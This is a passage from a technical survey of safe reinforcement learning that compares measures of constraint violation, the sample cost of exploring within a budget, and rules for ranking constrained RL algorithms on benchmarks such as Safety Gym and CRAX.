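Meeting these standards requires many test episodes. A hundred episodes include only five from the worst 5%. To conclude with 95% confidence that a policy exceeds its budget in fewer than 5% of episodes, an experimenter needs 59 consecutive episodes within budget. For a threshold of 0.1%, the experimenter needs about 3,000.

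### How long a violation lasts

Two episodes can have the same cost and different consequences. A robot that touches the edge of a hot zone 25 times, for one step each, has the same cost as one that stands inside it for 25 steps, but only the second may overheat. Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to distinguish such cases.

1. In each training episode $i$, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, $m_i$, and divide it by the episode's length $T_i$.
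2. For each batch $D$ of episodes that the algorithm collects between updates, keep the largest of these fractions, $\max_{i\in D} m_i/T_i$.
3. Divide training into thirds, so that later good behaviour cannot dilute early harm.
4. Within each third, average the highest 10% of the batch values.

A score of 0.5 therefore means that, in the worst batches, some episode had an unbroken violation lasting about half its length.

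Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms on a small task of their own, Circle2D, and on three standard simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each. In Circle2D, the agent has up to 50 steps to get near the centre of a circle without entering the forbidden area around it. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. WCSAC is a variant of soft actor-critic that limits CVaR instead of expected cost. Over successive thirds of training, CPO's EMCC score fell from 0.47 to 0.31 to 0.20, while WCSAC's was 0.56, 0.57 and 0.50. The two algorithms had the same proportion of unsafe steps, but WCSAC's came in longer stretches.

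EMCC failed on TRPOLag, a Lagrangian method that also limits how far each update can move the policy. On the three levels where agents could enter the forbidden area, TRPOLag learned to drive straight through it. Its final policies cost about 9 per episode, against a limit of 5. Because the straight path is short, TRPOLag's EMCC in the last third was only about 0.2, the lowest of the five algorithms on each level, even though its cost rate was the highest. Eckel and colleagues accept that EMCC has to be read alongside the cost curve, which showed the problem by staying above the limit.

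The second step of the calculation also tends to give higher scores to methods that collect more episodes per batch, even when the behaviour is identical. This is because the largest of ten values is likely to exceed a single value. CPO and TRPOLag collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, whereas the three methods based on soft actor-critic collected one. Suppose 2% of episodes contain a violation lasting half the episode and the rest contain none. With one episode per batch, the worst tenth of batches average 0.1. With ten, 18% of batches include a violation, so the worst tenth average 0.5. This makes the Circle2D result for CPO more convincing, since CPO scored lower despite its larger batches. It weakens another finding, that TRPOLag explored a second circle task more dangerously than SACLag. TRPOLag had the higher EMCC throughout that task, but it collected 20 episodes per batch and had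 about half SACLag's cost rate.

Dividing total cost by episode length keeps an episode from looking safe merely because it was short, which helps when robots fall over and end their episodes early. But it also gives 5 unsafe steps out of 10 the same score as 500 out of 1,000. Eckel and colleagues assume that one long violation is worse than many short ones. That suits heat or radiation, but 25 separate collisions are probably worse than leaning against a wall for 25 steps.

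### How often, and how quickly the agent recovers

Duration also matters across episodes, because an algorithm can go over budget and correct itself at once or stay over for weeks. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, introduced three measures of this and a Lagrangian algorithm, constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO). When the policy exceeds the budget, the algorithm adds an extra correction scaled by how strongly cost responds to changes in the policy. All three measures use epochs of 20,000 environment steps, and an epoch counts as a violation if its average episode cost exceeds the budget.

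- Violation frequency is the share of epochs that are over budget, within a fixed window of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the budget.
- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it, so 1 means that recovering cost no performance.

Violation frequency is measured only after the first 30% of the training budget, which excludes the first three million steps of the ten-million-step runs. This is reasonable for testing whether an algorithm stabilizes, but early in training, an agent that starts with no penalty on cost has not yet learned to avoid it. Learner C does all its harm in the first 20% of training, so its violation frequency is zero.

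Averaging cost within epochs removes more information. If one episode in an epoch of 20 has a cost of 500 and the other 19 have zero cost, the average is 25 and the epoch counts as safe. For the same reason, learner B's violation frequency is zero when measured over epochs of 20 episodes.

The measures often disagree. The table gives Belouadah and colleagues' results, averaged over seeds, for a simulated humanoid that must walk below a speed limit. APPO adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian method, and CUP improves the policy first and then moves it back towards the budget. Belouadah and colleagues also report the number of violations, which must mean the number of epochs over budget. On one task they report about 123 violations for CSPO and an average recovery of five epochs, and 123 separate violations of that length would not fit into a run of 500 epochs.

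| Algorithm | Epochs over budget | Time to safety (epochs) | Reward preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 36 | 6.3 | 1.06 |
| CSPO | 101 | 4.9 | 1.01 |
| APPO | 135 | 4.2 | 1.00 |

Among the algorithms compared, the less often one is over budget, the longer it takes to recover. Average time to safety can also improve when behaviour gets worse. A run with one violation lasting 200 epochs has an average of 200. If the same run also had 100 violations of one epoch each, the average would fall to about 3. Time to safety is therefore hard to interpret without the violation frequency.

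Reward preservation is less informative. It is close to 1 for nearly every algorithm on most of the nine tasks, and it is unreliable when returns are near zero or negative. If the return falls from −1 to −2, the ratio is 2, which looks like performance doubled. On a task where a car presses buttons, CSPO's final return was only 0.70, and its reward preservation of 1.0 had a standard deviation of 0.35 across seeds.

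### Separate constraints, safe episodes and the worst case

A total can also hide which limit an agent broke. Suppose a robot may have at most 5 collisions and 20 overheated steps per episode. One policy has 5 collisions and 20 overheated steps, and another has 20 collisions and 5 overheated steps. Both total 25, but only the first is feasible. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call a single total a good global summary, but also recommend plotting a separate count for each constraint, both during training and when the finished policy runs.

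Two further figures, the share of safe episodes and the largest violation, describe how often a policy fails and how badly. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) reports both for trained policies that steer a simulated vehicle. The vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane while following a path designed to lead outside it. Each algorithm had ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed.

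| Algorithm | Safe episodes | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 64.2% | 76.94 m |
| SACLag | 30.0% | 1.03 m |

CPO kept the vehicle in its lane more than twice as often as SACLag, but in CPO's worst episode the vehicle ended up nearly 77 metres beyond the boundary. SACLag left the lane in most episodes, and never by much more than a metre. SACLag's policies would be safer on a road with a wide verge, but beside a cliff, where a metre is as bad as 77, the share of episodes in which the vehicle stays in its lane is the better measure of safety.

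The share of safe episodes estimates how often a policy stays within its limit, so it can be used to test a chance constraint. The largest violation is harder to compare between papers because it tends to grow with the number of test episodes. If a paper doesn't report that number, its policy may look safer only because it was tested less. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100 test episodes, but is almost certain to appear in the 10,000 that Yun and colleagues ran.

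### Which measures to report

The next table applies several of these measures to the training histories of the three learners, treating each episode as one epoch.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed violation | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Excess cost | 0 | 12,500 | 15,000 |
| Episodes within budget | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Largest excess in one episode | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Longest run of episodes over budget | 0 | 1 | 200 |
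| Violation frequency after the first 30% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

A long list like this gives researchers more chances to pick a flattering row. Someone promoting C could report only the first and last rows. But requiring a single figure does not prevent this, because the researcher still chooses which one, and total cost, excess cost and cost to target each put a different learner first. Researchers can limit selective reporting by fixing the measures and the window before training starts, and by publishing the cost of every training episode so that others can calculate the rest.

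If there is room for only two figures, the most informative are excess cost and the largest excess in one episode. Dividing the first by the second gives the smallest possible number of episodes over budget, which is 500 for B and 200 for C. A run with the same excess cost as C but a largest excess of 900 could have gone over budget in as few as 17 episodes. Adding the share of episodes within budget gives the actual number over budget and the average size of a violation. If that average is far below the largest excess, a few extreme episodes account for a disproportionate part of the harm.

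All three figures should be calculated from the individual costs of every training episode. A feasible policy whose cost varies widely between episodes will then show violations, which is appropriate when each bad episode does real damage. The three figures leave out harm within the budget, which total cost includes, and how long a violation lasts within an episode. For a motor that overheats, it would be worth adding a fourth column for the longest unbroken violation in seconds, which is easier to interpret than a fraction of the episode. If there are several constraints, each needs its own set of figures, because unused heat allowance does not make a collision any safer.

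## Whether staying safe while learning takes more samples

Learner A never exceeds its budget and needs 800 episodes to reach the return target. Learner C runs at four times the budget for its first 200 episodes and reaches the target in 300. These invented numbers assume that an agent allowed to do harm learns faster. Real algorithms do not always face this trade-off, and when they do, its size depends mainly on what the agent knows before its first episode.

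### Trying and being told

An agent can find out that an action is unsafe by taking it, or someone can tell it beforehand. Without any prior information, it cannot guarantee that even its first action is safe. Suppose a robot has to leave a room by one of two identical doors, and one of them opens onto a staircase it would fall down. Whatever rule the robot uses to choose, the staircase could be behind the door that the rule picks at least half the time.

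Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove a similar limit for machines that move in continuous time. Part of the machine's motion comes from its actions and part from an unknown drift. At the edge of the safe region, a controller that has only the present state cannot guarantee that the machine will stay inside, because the drift might push it outwards with any strength. The controller can guarantee this if it also has a record of the machine's most recent movement, however brief. From that record it calculates how fast the machine moved under the previous action, and then changes the action enough to reverse the outward motion.

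This controller still requires engineers to supply a function that measures how far the machine is from danger, and to know roughly how actions affect the machine, for example that steering left turns a vehicle left. The actions must also be able to push the state in every direction. A car whose state includes both position and speed fails this condition, because braking changes the speed at once but the position only through the speed.

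A budget on expected cost is less restrictive because it allows occasional experiments. Suppose a robot knows a careful route with an expected cost of 20, its budget is 25, and no episode can cost more than 100. It can take an untried second route with probability $\tfrac{1}{16}$ in each episode and stay within budget even if that route always costs 100, because $\tfrac{15}{16}\times20+\tfrac{1}{16}\times100=25$. Ten trials of the new route then take about 160 episodes, whereas an agent free to exceed the budget needs ten. If the careful route has an expected cost of 24, the probability falls to $\tfrac{1}{76}$, and ten trials take about 760 episodes.

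In this example, safe exploration takes more samples, and the increase depends on how far the known policy's cost is below the budget. The robot is safe only on average, because any single experiment may incur a cost of 100.

### Optimism about cost

The 2020 algorithm OptCMDP, by Efroni and colleagues, allows violations during training. Before each episode, it does the following.

1. It estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from all earlier episodes, with a margin of error for each.
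2. It assumes the most favourable values within those margins, which means high rewards, low costs and convenient transitions.
3. It computes the policy with the highest return that meets the budget under these assumptions, and runs it.

If the assumptions are correct, the policy is good and feasible. If they are too optimistic, the agent visits the states it misjudged and collects data about them. The best feasible policy remains eligible as long as the true values lie within the margins of error.

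In the earlier example, the two routes have expected costs of 30 and 20 and returns of 100 and 0. Suppose the agent underestimates both costs by some $w$ no larger than 5. It then chooses a mixture that appears to cost 25 but really costs $25+w$. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes, so if $w=5/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$, the total excess cost after 10,000 episodes is about 1,000. The average excess is only 0.1 per episode, but the total keeps growing with more episodes.

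According to Yu and colleagues, both the regret and the total excess cost of OptCMDP over $K$ episodes are at most

$$\tilde O\big(H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}\big).$$

The excess here is the hard sum, so cautious episodes do not cancel dangerous ones.

### Pessimism about cost

OptPess-LP (2021) was the first algorithm to keep every training policy within the budget while its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. It starts with a safe baseline policy whose expected cost $d_b$ is known and lies below the budget $d$. It uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. The agent runs the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost is below $d$ by a sufficient margin. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is at most $d$.

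A pessimistic cost estimate must add two margins to the observed average, one for noise in the recorded costs and one for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Without the second, an agent could have an upper bound on every state's cost and still underestimate a policy's cost, because it underestimates how often that policy enters high-cost states.

In the two-route example, overestimating both costs by $w$ has the same effect as lowering the budget by $w$, so it loses more return when the careful route is closer to the budget. The regret bound contains this effect:

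$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}}{d-d_b}\right).$$

Halving the baseline's margin $d-d_b$ doubles the regret bound. The bound on average regret per episode falls as $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, so the agent then needs four times as many episodes to guarantee the same average regret.

Later algorithms were less pessimistic. DOPE (2022) improved the dependence on the number of states, and DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues, 2024) improved the dependence on episode length. DOPE's allowance for errors in the transition probabilities assumes that any single transition could change the remaining cost of the episode by up to $H$. Not every transition can have that large an effect, because an episode's cost lies between 0 and $H$ and so has a variance of at most $H^2/4$. Divided over $H$ steps, this averages at most $H/4$ per step, so a typical transition changes the expected remaining cost by something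 on the order of $\sqrt H$. DOPE+ therefore multiplies the error in the transition probabilities by $8\sqrt H$, compared with $2H$ in a corrected version of DOPE's formula. For $H=100$, the multipliers are 80 and 200.

The next table compares the bounds. Its last two columns give the number of episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, for an average regret of 5 with $H=100$, 100 states and 4 actions.

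| Algorithm | Regret bound | Excess cost in training | Episodes, margin 10 | Episodes, margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$ | same order as regret | $1.6\times10^{11}$ | $1.6\times10^{11}$ |
| OptPess-LP | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/(d-d_b)$ | 0 | $1.6\times10^{15}$ | $6.4\times10^{15}$ |
| DOPE | $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}/(d-d_b)$ | 0 | $1.6\times10^{13}$ | $6.4\times10^{13}$ |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}/(d-d_b)$ | 0 | $1.6\times10^{11}$ | $6.4\times10^{11}$ |

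At a margin of 10, DOPE+ has the same bound as OptCMDP, even though OptCMDP may exceed the budget. This doesn't show that safety requires no extra episodes, because the bound for OptCMDP may be far from tight. The lower bound that Yu and colleagues cite, $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$, corresponds to only 16 million episodes. Over three years, better estimates and proofs improved the bound ten-thousandfold from OptPess-LP to DOPE+ at a fixed margin, with no change in how safe the agent has to be. Differences between upper bounds are therefore weak evidence about how many extra episodes safety requires.

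The constants are also too large to be practical. Besides the term with $8\sqrt H$, the allowance in DOPE+ has a term that starts above $10^{12}$ for $H=S=100$ and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of visits. The cost of a step is at most 1, so the estimate for an action in a given state and step is useless until the agent has tried it there more than a trillion times. An agent that followed the formula literally would run its baseline until then.

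### Policies that stay inside the boundary

For policies with adjustable parameters, Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, use a log barrier. With a single cost, their algorithm maximises

$$J_r(\pi)+\eta\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. As the expected cost approaches the budget, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which pushes the policy back. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, estimates how far that policy is from the budget, and takes a step small enough to stay inside. It has to start from a feasible policy, since the logarithm does not exist outside the budget.

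Working close to the budget takes many samples. The weight on the cost gradient is $\eta/(d-J_c)$, where $d-J_c$ is the distance to the budget. If the true distance is 10 and the estimate is wrong by 0.5, the weight changes by about 5%. At a distance of 1, the same error can double it. Ni and Kamgarpour show that the number of samples needed for an accurate gradient grows as the inverse square of this distance. When the best policy uses the whole budget, the agent has to work closer to the budget as it improves.

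Their algorithm needs $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-6})$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, apart from an error due to the limited range of policies. C-NPG-PDA, which achieves zero violation only on average over its policies, needs $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-4})$.

Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the difference to safety during learning, but other differences between the methods could also explain it. They classify C-NPG-PDA as needing a generative model, while their own algorithm learns without one. Their guarantee also applies to the last policy, whereas C-NPG-PDA's applies to an average. The same table lists two methods for softmax policies, neither of them safe during training, at $\varepsilon^{-2}$ with a generative model and $\varepsilon^{-6}$ without one. Learning without a generative model can thus raise the exponent by more than the difference that Ni and Kamgarpour attribute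 to safety. These figures are also upper bounds, and nobody has shown that a safe policy-gradient method needs $\varepsilon^{-6}$.

### A result with almost no extra samples

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*. In reward-free reinforcement learning, the agent first explores without a reward. It then receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy without collecting more data. For example, a robot might map a warehouse before anyone has decided what it should fetch.

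The SWEET algorithm also has a safe baseline policy. For every policy, it calculates an upper bound on the error in that policy's predicted cost or return. If the baseline's own error bound is too large, the agent runs the baseline. Otherwise it runs the policy with the largest error bound among those whose predicted cost plus error bound is within the budget, because it can learn the most from that policy. It stops when even this policy's error bound is small.

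The agent must end up with accurate predictions for all policies, including unsafe ones it has never run on their own. It gets these predictions by mixing policies, as in the earlier example, where the robot can take an unknown route in one episode out of 16. The error limit for this mixture is at least a sixteenth of the error limit for the unknown route alone, so reducing the mixture's limit to a sixteenth of the error allowed for the route is enough. Since errors shrink as one over the square root of the number of samples, the general argument allows for $16^2=256$ times as many samples. In the two-route example, 16 times as many episodes are enough, so the general bound may be loose.

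Scale returns and costs so that an episode's total is at most 1. Let $z$ be the gap between the budget and the safest policy's cost, and $b$ the baseline's margin. When only the exploration has to be safe, SWEET needs at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{HS^2A}{z^2}\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{b^2}\Big)\right)$$

episodes, compared with $\tilde O(HS^2A/\varepsilon^2)$ for the best known method without constraints. Both grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is the sense in which safety adds nearly nothing. The margins can still make a large difference. With a budget of 0.25, a safest policy at 0.15, a baseline at 0.20 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound is 200 times the unconstrained one. For smaller $\varepsilon$, the baseline's term matters less and the ratio approaches 100. "Nearly no additional" holds only if the margins count as constants.

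Huang and colleagues also make assumptions that favour safe exploration. Their agent knows the cost of every action in every state from the start, so it only has to learn where its actions lead, whereas the agent in Yu and colleagues' setting must also learn the costs from noisy observations. The comparison is with an unconstrained agent that must prepare for every possible reward. That agent has to explore the whole environment, which multiplies the bound by $S$ compared with learning for one known reward. A safety requirement adds less to a task that already requires such thorough exploration. The agent also loses nothing by earning little during exploration, since there is no reward to earn.

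The result for larger environments is less favourable. Huang and colleagues extend SWEET to low-rank problems, in which a small number of hidden features determine the transitions. The agent explores partly by taking random actions at two steps of an episode, each with probability $b/6$. A baseline with less margin permits fewer random actions, and $1/b^2$ multiplies the term with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of being added to it. Halving the margin therefore at least quadruples the bound, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

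### Experiments with agents that know something

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the same combination of optimism and pessimism to neural networks. Its agent trains several models of the environment on the same data and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. It adds a penalty for this uncertainty to each policy's predicted cost and tries to keep the total within the budget. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and explores where the predictions differ most. It then maximises reward under the same constraint.

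Given some policies known to be safe, an idealised version of ActSafe is proven to keep every training policy feasible with high probability. The guarantee on return is narrower, because it compares the agent only with the best policy it can reach from the known ones through a series of small steps, each certified safe. If a robot can reach its best gait only through gaits that make it fall, staying safe lowers the return it can achieve, and more samples will not make up the difference.

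The first experiments used a pendulum with a speed limit, a cost budget of zero and ten episodes of exploration. ActSafe incurred no cost, unlike a variant that did not account for uncertainty and OPAX, an exploration method with no safety constraint. When the task was then to swing the pendulum upright, ActSafe reached a lower return than either.

As and colleagues also trained agents on camera images in Safety Gym for five million steps, with a cost budget of 25 and ten seeds. ActSafe had much lower costs during training than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, and a slightly lower return. All agents first had a warm-up of 200,000 steps (200 episodes) with no safety requirement, so their later safety depends partly on what they learned by incurring costs in the warm-up.

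Pessimism may have lowered the returns by acting like a smaller budget. Tomilin and colleagues tested the effect of budget size directly by training PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The return fell much more when the budget was lowered from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget was raised from 25 to 35.

In one experiment, ActSafe explored under a safety constraint yet needed fewer samples than OPAX to learn the task. A cart had to swing a pole upright and received a reward only when the pole was up and the cart was near the centre. It incurred a cost when it moved too far to either side. After one million steps of exploration, ActSafe had learned enough to solve the task, while OPAX had not but succeeded after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, the constraint kept ActSafe in a smaller region, where it found the rewarding states sooner, while OPAX also explored unsafe states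 that were irrelevant to the task.

In that case, the constraint helped the agent find the reward by narrowing where it looked. It would have hindered the agent if the reward had been outside the safe region or if the shortest way to learn about it had led through unsafe states. Because As and colleagues tested OPAX at only the two durations, the saving could be smaller than the 250,000 steps suggest. An agent that explored with purely random actions also did worse than ActSafe on this task, despite being free to enter unsafe states.

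*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of this approach. ActSafe cannot calculate the worst case over all plausible models, so its practical version uses the disagreement penalty, which the proof does not cover. It also gives up reward during its exploration phase. The newer algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number of complete models and accepts a policy only if it meets a tightened budget in every one. SBSRL optimises for reward from the start and changes its planned behaviour only when that behaviour would provide too little information.

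The proof requires enough sampled models for at least one to be close to reality. That number depends on a limit $B$ on how wrong the agent's initial model can be:

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables and $\phi$ increases with the required closeness. With $n=4$, $\phi=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, an initial model with $B=2$ calls for about 750,000 sampled models. With $B=1$, about 1,900 are enough. These are samples that a computer draws from its own model, so they cost computation and do no harm. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice. They report safe and efficient learning in simulation, including Safety Gym, and on a real robot.

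### Experiments with agents that know nothing

The algorithms that Tomilin and colleagues compared in CRAX start without a baseline or a model, so they must discover hazards by running into them. On two navigation tasks, pushing a block to a goal and driving in a circle inside a boundary, every method clearly exceeded the budget during training. Tomilin and colleagues explain that an agent must discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

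Averaged over eight tasks with ten seeds each, the results at first suggest a trade-off between learning speed and safety. P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, at 0.59, but also the most cumulative violation on nearly every task. PPOLag's mean efficiency was 0.51. PPOPID violated less than PPOLag but learned more slowly, with a mean efficiency of 0.48.

The individual tasks fit this pattern less well.

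- P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on only five of the eight tasks.
- Tomilin and colleagues write that P3O violated most on every task except the circle task. On two others, no method violated at all, so this can be true of at most five tasks.
- FOCOPS had the highest efficiency on three tasks, including the one with the block. On all three, P3O was both slower and less safe.
- PPOPID learned faster than PPOLag on the circle task and on the task where a humanoid has to keep below a speed limit, while also violating less.

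The FOCOPS results show that an algorithm without prior knowledge can sometimes be safer while also needing fewer samples. But FOCOPS does not avoid the tradeoff in general, since it hardly learned at all on three other tasks.

Since reward efficiency ignores cost, P3O's advantage may also come partly from exceeding the cost budget rather than from learning faster. Returns also depend on the PPO clip, which limits how far a single update can change the policy. On the block task, reducing the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of P3O, PPOLag and PPOPID from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. The clip has nothing to do with safety, but it made more difference on this task than the choice between these methods.

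Training first without a safety constraint did not reliably help either. On the hardest versions of four tasks, Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent without a constraint for half the steps, then used a safe algorithm to train the same policy for the other half. This improved results only on a task where a two-legged robot walks between hazards. On the task with a robot arm, every method except FOCOPS ended over budget. Starting instead with easier versions of the same task, under the usual budget, helped most methods on three of the four tasks.

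### How much of the price is due to safe training

In small environments, most of the extra samples come from the demand for a strictly feasible result, which an agent can face even if it trains recklessly. Converting the regret bound of DOPE+ into a number of episodes gives

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{S^2AH^5}{(d-d_b)^2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Liu and colleagues give a corresponding bound of $\tilde O(SAH^5/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2))$ for an algorithm that may exceed the budget in training but returns a strictly feasible mixture. If the baseline is the safest policy, $d-d_b=\zeta$ and the two bounds differ only by a factor of $S$, which a better proof may remove.

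The dependence on the gap is unavoidable, because an agent that stays within budget in every episode and has low average regret also produces a strictly feasible mixture of policies, so Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound for strict feasibility applies to it. In the worst case, therefore, an agent that may go slightly over budget both during and after training needs far fewer samples than one that must always stay within budget. If the final policy must be strictly feasible and a good baseline is available, allowing the agent to go over budget during training saves far fewer samples, and perhaps none.

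Prior knowledge makes safe training possible, but it does not by itself remove the need for extra samples. A baseline whose cost is just under the budget is safe but nearly useless for exploration. With a budget of 25, replacing a baseline of cost 24 with one of cost 15 increases the margin from 1 to 10 and reduces the DOPE+ bound by a factor of 100. This holds even if the lower-cost baseline has a much lower return, because the bound does not depend on the baseline's return. Someone preparing a robot for safe learning should therefore look for a starting policy that leaves plenty of the budget unused before trying to make it perform well.

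Knowledge of the environment has to be correct as well as plentiful. SBSRL requires a chosen limit $B$ on the initial model's error. If $B$ is too small, the real machine may behave unlike any of the sampled models, and the safety guarantee no longer holds. If $B$ is too large, the models include so many dangerous possibilities that no policy is safe in all of them, and the agent cannot begin to learn.

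## Ranking algorithms by return, samples and cost

Algorithms can always be ranked by a single number. When return, samples and cost are considered together, one algorithm ranks above another only if it dominates it, meaning that it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. If the measures were unrelated and ties never occurred, one algorithm would dominate the other in only a quarter of pairs. Dominance is even less common when a higher return tends to come with a higher cost.

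In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared six algorithms on several tasks, training all six equally on each task. On a task where a robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle, their own algorithm, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), had the highest return and the fewest unsafe steps both during and after training. The table gives their results for a Safety Gym task where a robot must reach a goal without entering hazards.

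| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Return | Unsafe steps after training | Unsafe steps during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | ignores it | 13.65 | 5.41% | 12.80% |
| Safety Layer | corrects each action before the robot takes it | 13.64 | 5.17% | 5.79% |
| Lagrangian | adjusts a single fine | 12.28 | 2.47% | 4.31% |
| Recovery RL | switches to a second policy when risk is high | 12.24 | 4.06% | 6.40% |
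| FAC | learns a separate fine for each state | 9.66 | 1.84% | 3.97% |
| USL | adds a fixed penalty and corrects actions | 6.36 | 1.49% | 3.07% |

The Lagrangian method dominates Recovery RL, but neither algorithm dominates the other in any of the remaining fourteen pairs. Recovery RL has fewer unsafe steps than Safety Layer after training but more during training. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends measuring safety separately in the two phases because each measure reveals details that the other does not.

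To rank such algorithms, someone has to add a rule that says which differences matter.

### Safety Gym's dominance rule

Ray and colleagues use a rule with two parts. Every agent with a feasible final policy ranks above every agent without one. Between two feasible agents $A_1$ and $A_2$ with equal numbers of training steps, $A_1$ dominates if

$$J_r(A_1)\ge J_r(A_2)\ \text{ and }\ \rho_c(A_1)<\rho_c(A_2),\qquad\text{or}\qquad J_r(A_1)>J_r(A_2)\ \text{ and }\ \rho_c(A_1)\le\rho_c(A_2).$$

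Here $J_r$ is the final policy's expected return and $\rho_c$ is the cost rate over all of training, which Ray and colleagues prefer to excess cost. The rule omits samples because both agents use the same number. Ray and colleagues present this as one common rule among several and expect other situations to need different ones.

The three invented learners end with the same return, so the rule ranks the feasible ones by cost rate. C dominates A because its rate is 0.024 and A's is 0.025, even though C has an excess cost of 15,000 and A has none. If the rule used excess cost instead, A would dominate C. The ranking also depends on the length of the run, as it does with total cost. After 900 episodes, C's cost rate is still 0.026, so A would dominate C even under the original rule.

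B's rank depends on how many final episodes the experimenter averages. Its last episode costs 50, so if only that episode counts, B is infeasible and ranks below both A and C. Its last ten episodes average 25, which makes B feasible and ties it with A. The average is exactly 25 for any even number of final episodes and $25(1+1/k)$ for an odd number $k$, so B is still slightly over budget, at about 25.2, when $k=101$.

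The rule does not rank infeasible agents against each other. If the standard for the six algorithms in the table above were zero cost, which is what Zhang and colleagues aim for, all six would fail and be left unranked. A robot that never moves, however, may have no cost. It is then feasible, and only another agent with no cost can dominate it.

### The 2019 scores

Returns and costs differ in scale between environments, so Ray and colleagues divide them by the results of PPO, which ignores cost. For an environment $E$, the normalised return, violation and cost rate are

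$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^E},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\,J_c-d)}{\max(\epsilon,\,J_c^E-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E}.$$

The superscript $E$ marks PPO's values at the end of training, and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. Ray and colleagues average each score over environments and seeds, then apply their rule to the averages, requiring a violation of zero "or within noise of zero". TRPO is TRPO-Lagrangian without the fine, so it ignores cost as PPO does. Their results over all 18 environments with constraints, with three seeds per environment, are below.

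| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |

CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods because its final policies had on average 59% of PPO's excess over the cost budget, even though it earned more than twice the return of either. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has both a higher return and a higher cost rate.

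On a smaller set of six environments, which Ray and colleagues recommend to researchers with limited computing power, TRPO-Lagrangian does dominate, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. Its dominance depends on the 0.001 difference in cost rate.

In the six environments with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of 0.0 and a violation of 0.021. CPO had a return of 0.552 and a violation of 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's. The rule ranks PPO-Lagrangian higher despite its zero return. That ranking makes sense for someone who must deploy one of the two policies, but it is little help to a researcher choosing which algorithm to develop further.

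Averaging can also hide a serious failure. A mean violation of 0.018 over 18 environments could come from small excesses everywhere or from a violation of 0.324 in one environment alone. Dividing by PPO's excess also inflates violations when PPO barely exceeds the budget. With a budget of 25, if PPO has a cost of 26 and another method has 35, the second method's violation is 10. If PPO is within budget, the denominator is $10^{-6}$, and an excess of 1 becomes a violation of one million. This did not happen in Safety Gym, but PPO stayed within budget on three of the 24 tasks in the later benchmark CRAX, so the formula is unsuitable for that benchmark.

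These scores are useful mainly as a historical record. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the results do not show the best each class of algorithm can do.

### Counting wins and safe tasks

For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues counted the tasks on which each method was safe and the tasks it won, out of 24 (eight environments at three levels of difficulty). A method is safe on a task if its final policy has an average cost below 25, and it wins if it has the highest return among the safe methods. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward, PPOSauté lets the agent observe how much of its budget remains, and CRPO alternates between improving the return and reducing the cost.

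The last two columns of the table repeat the counts for the same trained policies with a limit of 26.25, which is 5% higher.

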